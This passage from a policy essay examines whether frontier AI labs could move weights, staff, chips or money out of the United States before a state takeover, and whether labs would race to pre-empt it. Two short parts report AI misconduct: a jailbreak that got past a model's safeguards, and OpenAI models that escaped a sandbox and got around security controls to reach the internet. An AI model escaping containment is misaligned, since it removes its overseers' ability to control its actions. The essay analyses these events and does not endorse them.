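In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with its rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had summoned Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. In April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

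China had power over two Chinese citizens who were in Beijing, though not over a Singapore company's share register. It could also make business harder for Meta, which sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies. An order to undo a sale can return the shares and money, but it is much less clear how it could undo what Meta's engineers had learned from the product's code and the people who wrote it.

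### What could move and what could not

| | Paribas | Nexperia | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What left, or was allegedly leaving | Control of the Swiss and Belgian subsidiaries | Technology, money and production capacity | Headquarters, code and core engineers |
| What a government could still reach | The French parent and its chairman | European factories for the Dutch, the packaging plant for China | The founders, once they were in China |
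| Warning | Years of public debate, then five months from the election to the sale | Almost none before the Dutch order | No ban in force when the company moved |
| How the state replied | Prosecution, then a negotiated return | Control over decisions, with a court suspending the chief executive | Travel bans and an order to undo the sale |

Control of a foreign subsidiary was the easiest thing to move, because the shares could be sold without moving the subsidiary's staff, offices or customers. But the seller needed a buyer that the government could not pressure. Pargesa was in Switzerland and its backers had little to fear from the French government, whereas Meta had business to lose in China.

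Nexperia could not move its factories in time. The money it had sunk into its packaging plant in China gave the Chinese government leverage over the whole company, which is an example of the obsolescing bargain.

People are easier to move than some assets and harder to move than others. They can board a plane, but they have families, passports and reasons to come back. The French and Chinese governments both pressured individuals when the assets were hard to recover, and neither government needed the individual to be guilty of an illegal transfer. This personal risk might deter a lab's leaders from moving assets even when the move made financial sense.

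None of the three cases closely matches a lab copying its model weights to a foreign subsidiary. Paribas used the most similar legal method, and Manus had the most similar assets. A lab that combined the two approaches would build up a subsidiary abroad, give it the weights and some of the researchers, and then sell control of it to a friendly buyer before a merger law took effect. The government could still take the original weights, but it would not have the only copy. The Paribas case doesn't show whether American law would allow the transfer, because France had no export controls on bank shares in 1981.

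Paribas also had far more time than a lab might get. Nine months passed between Mitterrand's election and the final law, and the government argued its case in public throughout. The Dutch order was in force for 12 days before it became public. A government that prepared a merger in secret could give the labs just as little notice.

### The exits that nobody recorded

These cases are well known because a government objected. A company that moves its patents or best engineers abroad years before any threat becomes public can describe the move as ordinary expansion, and ministers have no reason to investigate. Paribas's foreign ventures of the late 1970s caused no comparable scandal, although they had the same purpose as the 1981 sale. A company that considers leaving but drops the idea on its lawyers' advice leaves even less of a record, perhaps only an unpublished memo.

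These cases are therefore not a reliable basis for estimating how often exits succeed or how often governments retaliate. Retaliation is probably overrepresented, because it brought the cases to public attention. Successful exits may be more common than they appear, but so may attempts that companies abandoned before moving anything, so a success rate estimated from these cases could be too low or too high.

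## Whether a frontier lab could leave the United States

A lab that combined the methods of Paribas and Manus would have to get its weights and researchers under foreign control before the US government stopped it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the president could easily block such a move. The paper considers a full exit, in which a company puts itself beyond the reach of American officials. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and stop relying on American cloud companies, because the government could enforce its restrictions through them.

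### The president's powers over a departing lab

Redwood's argument relies on two existing powers. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations determine what needs a license to leave the country. They already cover advanced AI chips, and shipping a chip abroad counts as an export even if the owner stays the same. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by freezing assets and blocking transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A departing lab would almost certainly have to deal with foreign banks or suppliers, so Redwood expects the act to apply even if no chip crossed the border. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

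The president can use both powers without Congress. By contrast, Redwood notes that precedent bars a president from seizing private property without Congress's consent, and that the sections of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed seizure have expired. Redwood therefore thinks that blocking an exit is much easier than nationalizing a lab, and that exit controls would come first if the government did both.

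### The June 2026 order

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department showed how quickly it could act. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

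The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases.

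Commerce backed down in stages. On June 26 it allowed major American firms and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on June 30 that neither model needed a license any longer. Access began to return the next day. Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

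*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed (S&P Global, 2026). A lab preparing to leave would have to assume that an order to stop could arrive at any time.

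### Weights and methods

A lab's model weights are the quickest thing to move. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fill 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send that abroad in about half an hour.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the government has stronger legal power over a model's weights than over access to the model. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a customer who types a question into Fable sees the answer, not the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it wrote that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology.

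Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

These objections would do little to help a departing lab, because it would need to send the weights themselves, and the essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Legion Legaltech challenged the June order in court on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts had little time to settle the question.

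The government's main difficulty is restricting a lab's weights before the lab sends them abroad. The Biden administration had planned a general export category for weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Commerce instead sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license. Until a lab receives such a letter, it can apparently send its weights to a subsidiary in a friendly country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the June letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a country, so the United States would claim control over a copy already abroad. Enforcing that claim would require the host country's help or pressure on the lab's American managers. A lab that expects a merger therefore has a reason to send a copy early, and the government has a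 reason to restrict the weights before it announces its plan.

Training methods are harder to control. The June letter named two models, so it would probably not have stopped a researcher from rebuilding a training method from memory in another country. Redwood doubts that this remembered knowledge would be enough to compete with the labs that stayed.

### Staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Moving most of them would probably take many months because they would need homes and work permits, and Redwood points out that nobody could organize the move in secret. Manus moved its core engineers in one summer, but it was a much smaller company. A few dozen researchers could leave within weeks, and the measures Redwood describes probably would not stop them.

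Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate how many engineers a ban on foreign nationals locks out of their own models. They put the foreign-born share of technical staff at up to 70 percent in the leading labs and conclude that the ban locks out most engineers, but many foreign-born employees are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the government approved 219 Anthropic workers for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled staff, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, which equals about 4 percent of the September headcount. Some of those workers may have left, and other employees hold different visas, so the share the order locked out was probably between the two figures.

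The order established that Commerce can bar foreign researchers from the models they build, overnight and without changing their visas. Visas give the government further leverage. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* stresses that this describes a risk and does not show that any such action has begun.

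Both tools could backfire on a government that wanted to keep a lab's talent. China stopped the founders of Manus from leaving the country. Canceling a researcher's visa would instead send the researcher abroad, where a foreign lab could hire them.

### Chips and data centers

Redwood estimates that a frontier lab would have to move millions of chips to take its computing power abroad, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. The lab could instead try to buy new capacity abroad, but Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Rebuilding at a similar scale would probably take longer, even with the government's permission.

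The lab would also still owe money for the computing capacity it left behind. Anthropic (2026) filed publicly on October 26 to sell shares on the stock market. A November 10 amendment put its contractual obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic may owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts.

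An earlier, confidential draft covered $518 billion of these plans. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the terms, which show how much of the cost Anthropic could avoid by leaving the United States.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | $111.1 billion by July 2033 | No, it must pay for any shortfall in use |
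| Amazon | $110 billion by April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion through 2029 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Terms not reported |

If Anthropic stopped using Google, Amazon and Microsoft, it would still owe them $252.5 billion, nearly twice the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes these figures from the filing. After moving abroad, Anthropic could refuse to pay, but creditors would pursue any assets it still had in the United States.

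Redwood assumes that most of the labs' computing power is in the United States, but says it did not find good estimates for every company. The assumption holds for at least Anthropic. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, which draws on Dow Jones, reports that most of the company's data centers are in the United States. It also reports that Anthropic is expanding abroad to depend less on the country, mainly because of local opposition to data centers and the risk of new rules and power failures.

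More data center capacity abroad would weaken Redwood's case only slightly. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so Washington could press them to stop supplying a lab that left. The lab's foreign data centers would keep running, but it would fall behind as its rivals bought newer chips.

### Money and customers

A lab could move its money abroad almost as fast as its model weights, since a bank transfer takes days at most. But the government could freeze the money first with an order under the emergency powers act, and Redwood notes that any international bank wanting to do business in the United States would have to avoid the lab.

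Anthropic's stock market listing will tie it more closely to American investors. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $59 billion at the midpoint. A listed company also has to tell its shareholders about major plans, so it could hardly keep a relocation secret.

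Anthropic earned 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to Mint's *Explained*. If it lost all of that by leaving, it would keep 52 percent, less than the 57 percent of its value that the threatened firm in the earlier example needed to keep abroad. Revenue is only a rough guide to value, and some of these customers would buy from Anthropic directly. But the 52 percent figure excludes the cost of replacing the data centers and the effect of any federal ban on buying from the lab. Anthropic has already faced a partial ban without trying to leave. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

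### Whether courts or allies would get in the way

Of the two legal tools Redwood identifies, the emergency powers act is more vulnerable to legal challenge. A court had recently ruled against Trump's use of the act to impose tariffs, but Redwood thinks the ruling matters little here, because tariffs are taxes and a departing lab would face an outright prohibition. The distinction is reasonable, since the act was written to let the president block transactions.

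The Berman Amendment is a more awkward limit, because it bars the president from using the act to control "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review, a model and its outputs are arguably covered. If a court agreed, the president could still freeze a lab's bank accounts but would have to rely on the export rules to stop its weights from leaving the country. Those rules have no such limit, though they exempt software that is already widely available.

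Even an order with a weak legal basis might stay in force long enough to stop a lab from leaving. Anthropic thought the June order was unjustified but still obeyed it within hours. A lab trying to leave before a merger would gain little from winning in court a year later.

Redwood argues that Washington would override its allies, because it has pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings, threatened allies over chip sales to China and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. None of these disputes involved an ally that had taken in an American company. The June order is more relevant because it made no exception for users in allied countries. But it lasted only 18 days, and foreign developers used the shutdown to advertise open-weight models, so it is weak evidence that Washington would keep up a long dispute. Washington might not need to, since Redwood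 suggests that it could spare the host country and instead prosecute the lab's leaders and cut off the lab's American services.

### Leaving in part

A full exit against the president's wishes therefore looks close to impossible for a lab like Anthropic. But a lab could move part of its business abroad, or its founders could leave without the company.

Opening a foreign subsidiary is the easiest step, and the subsidiary could employ researchers who cannot or will not work in the United States. But as long as the American parent controlled it, the US government could give orders to the parent. Selling control, as Paribas did, would be risky because the emergency powers act covers sales to foreign buyers.

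Data centers abroad protect a lab against an American moratorium or power shortage. They also give the host government leverage over the lab, just as Nexperia's packaging plant in China gave the Chinese government leverage over Nexperia. The lab would still need American permission for its chips.

Moving the headquarters might even make things worse. The June order counted any company not incorporated in the United States as a foreign national. Under a similar order, a lab that had reincorporated abroad would need a license to receive weights from its own American offices. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and changing that would normally require approval from its board and shareholders. Once the share sale is complete, the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, but a trust with no financial interest in the company will have the power to elect most of the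 directors.

The government would have the most trouble stopping founders who resigned and started again abroad. They would leave behind the model weights, the contracts and most of the money. Each of Anthropic's seven founders plans to sell about $250 million of shares in the company's IPO, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The combined $1.75 billion is about 2.5 percent of what the company owes in the next year, mostly for computing. The founders would need a rich foreign backer and would start well behind, so money alone would rarely be reason enough to try.

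### Relocation as a threat

Redwood concludes that labs cannot bargain by threatening to relocate, and notes that they have tried before. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California, where state officials were examining the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave.

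These statements are a poor guide to how a lab would bargain with the federal government. OpenAI could have withdrawn from Europe by switching off a service, while keeping its researchers and most of its computing power in America. It could have moved to Texas without an export license. The federal government could stop a lab from leaving the country, whereas neither the European Union nor California could have stopped OpenAI from leaving.

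A public threat to leave might also provoke an order blocking the move. A lab that seriously intended to leave would have reason to keep quiet until its weights were abroad, so a lab that talks openly about leaving is probably bargaining.

A lab can more credibly threaten to build its next data center in another country, or warn that its researchers will resign. The president can forbid a company to export chips it already has, but he would find it much harder to make investors pay for new ones in Virginia or to make researchers who have resigned return to work.

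## Speeding up to secure a position before the merger

A lab that cannot leave the country still sets its own schedule until the takeover. Even without a serious rival, it would have reasons to hurry, because the work it finishes by then affects how much its owners receive and how much a new owner can undo.

### What a deadline does to a single lab

Suppose a lab worth $100 billion is training a model that will add $20 billion to its value, and the takeover is due a month before training ends. The state will pay 40 percent of the company's value on the day of the takeover, counting nothing for an unfinished model. If the lab speeds up enough to finish in time, its owners receive another $8 billion, so they gain from any shortcut that costs them less than that. The reward for finishing would be $20 billion with full compensation and zero with none, although in the latter case the owners would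 still want to sell as much as they could before the takeover.

If the state pays for whatever a lab has on the day of the takeover, generous compensation can give the owners more reason to hurry, even though it makes them less likely to flee. Owners also have less to lose from skipping tests, because the state has to deal with any missed flaws that appear after the takeover.

A lab can also try to make government agencies depend on it. If agencies use the lab's models for their daily work, a new owner has to keep the service running and probably needs the people who run it. If agencies depended on Anthropic in this way, that did not prevent the February 2026 ban on federal use of its models, but government agencies were among the first users to regain access after the June order.

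Other steps are hard for a later regulator to reverse. Once a lab releases a model, customers build products on it, and a lab that has handed much of its research to AI cannot quickly rehire the people who used to do it. A lab that took these steps before a merger would be acting like the landowners who cut their pines before the woodpeckers arrived.

Hurrying could also bring the takeover forward if it led a lab to build a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold. The Cairo Review lists such a model among the events that might push Washington toward nationalization.

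### Honda's first cars

In 1961 Honda was the world's largest motorcycle maker but had never sold a car. Japan was preparing to open its market to foreign carmakers, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry doubted that the country's many small producers could compete with American carmakers. It proposed sorting the existing carmakers into three groups, for mass-market cars, minicars and specialty vehicles, and restricting new entrants, which would have left out any company with no car in production.

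In January 1962 Soichiro Honda, the company's founder, told his engineers to build a small sports car and a light truck. The company showed prototypes that year, and the government sent its bill to parliament in early 1963. Honda began selling the T360, a very small truck, in August 1963 and the S500, a two-seat sports car, in October. The bill never came to a vote, and the ministry gave up on it in 1964. Banks and many industrialists had feared it would give officials too much control over investment.

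Honda appears to have developed the vehicles in a hurry. The T360 truck had a high-revving engine closely related to the sports car's, an odd choice for deliveries. Honda did not sell a true mass-market car until the N360 of 1967. But with the T360 and S500, it was producing both a minicar-class vehicle and an ordinary passenger car, as it needed to if the ministry was about to close the list.

Histories of the company commonly repeat this account, and the dates fit it. The motive is less certain, because the evidence comes largely from Honda's own company history and its founder's recollections, and the story flatters the company and its founder. Honda had also set up a small team to develop cars in 1958, three years before the ministry's plan. Most likely, Honda intended to make cars anyway and the plan made it start selling them sooner, with whatever it could get ready.

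Honda's case is a better guide to smaller AI companies than to OpenAI and Anthropic, because Honda was trying to get onto a list and those two would be on any list a government drew up. If a smaller company fears that a merger would reserve frontier research for the merged entity, it might rush out a large model to qualify. By contrast, Senator Sanders's bill exempts companies with small AI receipts, which gives a company just below the threshold a reason to grow more slowly.

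### What a lab could bring forward

| Step | What the lab gains before the takeover | What it might cut |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | A finished model that counts toward the price | Work on security and alignment before the run |
| Release | Revenue, and customers who depend on the model | Testing |
| Use of a new model in the lab's own research | Faster progress on the next model | Time to check the new model before it helps build its successor |
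| Stock-market listing | A public price to cite in a dispute over compensation | Time to prepare the accounts and disclosures |

The third step would be the hardest for outsiders to notice, because a lab can use a model internally without announcing it. Testing time is already short, even without a takeover. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

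Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, after raising $81.3 billion, UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A listing also has political uses, but it is an unreliable way to secure a better price. Although Paribas had a stock price, the French state's first offer was far below the bank's own estimate.

### The slowdown of 2026

Talk of state ownership grew during the year. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI was linked in June to a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", to which it would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out. By July, Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give the government 5 percent of their equity, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. CBS News' *The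 Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cited a Cato Institute count of 41 companies in which the administration held stakes by about the end of November, about twice Cato's earlier figure. President Trump said on November 23 that he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia too.

The leading labs' public conduct showed no sign that this talk made them speed up. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that by September 9 the company was publicly appealing for a slower race. Later that month, it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls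 and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt it competitively.

On November 30 both companies went further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

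Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This limits the step that outsiders would find hardest to see. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time.

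Neither company wants to stop developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include speed limits for every frontier lab. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, OpenAI calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is an argument against merging the labs.

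### How much the labs really slowed

The Anthropic delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

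Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic did delay something, because the prospectus filed on October 26 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. The disclosure complicates thezvi's conclusion, drawn from the same prospectus, that Anthropic would not pace its development on its own. In his reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Ordinary competition thus gives Anthropic a strong reason to hurry whether or not anyone plans to take it over.

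Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models on November 9, ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches concludes that the products that bring in money this quarter arrived on schedule, while a training run nobody can see was delayed. A lab expecting a takeover might also focus on current sales and put less effort into models that would mature after the deadline, but so might any company about to sell shares to the public.

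### Why the pauses settle little

The threat was also mild. A 5 percent stake would leave a lab's managers in charge, and OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly promoting the idea. The Sanders bill would have taken much more but had little chance of passing. Labs that did not expect a takeover had no reason to rush to get ahead of one, so we cannot infer from their slowing down what they would do if they did expect one.

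OpenAI paused after incidents, and even a lab that badly wanted to speed up might have to stop after its own model broke out. Haste could have caused the incidents, but commercial rivalry would explain that haste just as well as an expected merger would. Anthropic's reason was security, and a company that fears theft has a commercial interest in protecting its weights, whatever the government intends.

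The wish to avoid harsher rules is the most awkward explanation, because it could make labs slow down instead of speeding up. A lab that fears a takeover may train more slowly to convince officials that they can leave it in private hands. Slower training would then be evidence that the threat was having an effect. Both companies have asked for rules that bind their competitors as well. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that test for longer do not fall behind.

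Anthropic is probably not slowing down mainly to please the current administration, since it warns in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Heather A. Cam, notes that the six weeks end close to the date when the new Congress takes its seats. But Anthropic disclosed the delay about a week before voters elected that Congress, though it might have expected the result.

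### Telling a takeover rush from an ordinary race

If a lab is hurrying because of a takeover threat, its pace should change with political news. It would speed up when a merger bill cleared a committee, even if no competitor had released anything, and slow down when the bill died. Researchers could compare release and training dates with betting odds on the bill, much as Norman and Schlenker compared oil prices with betting odds on the Waxman-Markey bill. They could also compare American labs with foreign ones that the bill would not affect, although foreign labs might speed up to keep pace with the Americans.

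The kind of work a lab speeds up would be better evidence that it expects a takeover than its overall pace. Commercial competition gives a lab reason to finish its current model sooner and to order chips for later models, while the threat of a takeover favors only work that will be ready by the deadline. A lab that shortened its tests and rushed its releases while canceling data centers due in three years would seem to expect to lose its independence. Anthropic's computing commitments stretch to 2045, which suggests that it does not expect this soon, although a lab might also sign such contracts if it thought the state would take over the payments.

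If the Sanders bill has caused a rush, the rush should ease when the bill lapses in January 2027, as the new Congress convenes. But Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run that month, so its pace will probably pick up for unrelated reasons. Better evidence would come from inside the labs. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. These evaluators might be able to see whether managers shortened a test, and whether the managers cited a rival's launch or a vote in Congress as the reason.

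## Competing to be the company the others are merged into

Finishing a training run before a takeover benefits a lab even if it has no rivals, but its position relative to other labs also matters if the government plans to build the merged entity around one of them. The chosen lab's leaders would probably stay in charge, and its researchers would keep their training methods, safety practices and culture. The other labs' leaders would lose their authority, and their staff would have to adopt the chosen lab's practices or leave. Founders who care mainly about how AI gets built might value being chosen more than any compensation.

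A takeover does not have to make labs compete to be the surviving company. Schneier and Sanders want to turn both OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies. Neither company would absorb the other, so they would have no reason to outdo each other, although both would have a strong reason to resist.

### What rivals spend on winning

Economists call a competition a contest if each rival's effort raises its chance of winning and nobody gets the effort back. In the best-known model, a lottery that Gordon Tullock described in 1980, a rival's chance of winning is proportional to its effort, as *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) explains. A lab that makes a quarter of the total effort has a one-in-four chance of winning.

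Suppose *n* equal labs compete, and the winner ends up with something worth *W* and each loser with something worth *L*. If one lab spends *x* and all the labs together spend *X*, that lab's expected payoff is

*L* + (*W* − *L*) × *x*/*X* − *x*

The lab keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. If its rivals' spending stays the same, an extra dollar raises its chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*², so it stops where

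(*W* − *L*) × (*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1

Equal labs spend equal amounts, which means that *X* = *nx*. Putting this into the equation and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*W* − *L*)(*n* − 1)/*n*²

With four labs and a gap of $100 billion between winning and losing, each lab spends $18.75 billion, for a total of $75 billion. A one-in-four chance of winning is worth $25 billion, so after that spending each lab is only $6.25 billion better off than if it had accepted defeat. If the government drew lots instead, each lab would keep the full $25 billion. With a gap of $20 billion, each lab spends $3.75 billion, for a total of $15 billion.

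How much labs spend competing to be the surviving company depends only on the gap between what the winner and the losers receive. If the government paid every lab an extra $50 billion, the labs would compete just as hard. Generous compensation can therefore persuade a lab not to flee abroad, but it reduces competition at home only if it narrows that gap.

How the government chooses also matters. If it always picked the lab that made the most effort, the contest would become an all-pay auction, in which equal labs together spend, on average, the entire $100 billion.

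Tullock's lottery leaves out a lot, including the inequalities between real labs. In the formula, a lab's effort burdens only that lab, whereas hurried AI research could endanger everyone. A dollar spent on lobbying also has the same effect in the formula as a dollar spent on research, although research may still be useful after the contest is over.

### When the race is dangerous

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) also accounts for the shared danger. The prize in the paper is commercial leadership rather than control of a merged company, but a lab that wanted to be chosen for its technology would face a similar decision.

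Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a single share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that spends more on capabilities finishes sooner but has less time to learn about safety before its models become dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

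If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a certain value and the winner gets an extra prize worth three times that. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish at the same time.

Gan then asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay. Danger here means cumulative hazard, which for small risks is close to the probability of catastrophe. For racing labs, the threshold is

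*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to win. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, *κ* of 0.075 and *π* of one half, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month.

If the labs had to follow a common rule, the threshold would be only 0.25 percent, because a month's delay would lose them a month's interest but wouldn't put any lab behind the others. If the labs decided separately but speed didn't affect who wins, the threshold would rise to 0.75 percent, because each lab would count only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The competition to win accounts for the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

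| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Two racing labs | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Four or five racing labs | 95 percent, the maximum | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

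The first row is an assumption rather than a finding. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities, then set *κ* to produce that result. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate how hard labs race, only to suggest why they would race that hard if they did.

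Even this explanation depends on how dangerous AI is. Assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan attributes about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule to the contest, based on the average of two calculations. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, labs would race past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although the questions did not cover a full-speed takeoff.

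### More labs or a bigger prize

Each lab spends less as more rivals join in Tullock's lottery, but races harder in Gan's main calculation. When a fourth lab joins three others, the benefit of finishing a month earlier hardly changes, but Gan keeps the total danger fixed, so each lab takes only a quarter of it into account instead of a third. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may do less research as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

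In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs and 75 percent with three, which gives some support to the argument that merging labs reduces racing. But a planned merger can enlarge the prize while the labs are still separate. When Gan raises the prize from three times what every lab keeps to nine times, the three labs spend the maximum on capabilities and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. When the prize only equals what every lab keeps, they spend 8 percent and the chance is 49 percent. A plan that took away most of the losing labs' value could therefore make the race more dangerous in the months before the merger.

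Open publication has the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every lab publishes its capabilities findings immediately, all of them work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead, which removes the contest. Each lab's research also moves every other lab forward, so each has to consider all the danger its research adds. The labs then slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule.

Gan calls this an ideal case and gives three reasons real publication would fall short of it. A lab that publishes late keeps a lead until then, labs can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read the findings. The last problem is serious for a government that wants a merger to stay ahead of China.

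A lab that slows down alone achieves much less. If one of the three labs slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for internal controls and outside audits but does not limit speed. If the accord led labs to spend more on safety, they would offset part of the benefit by racing faster.

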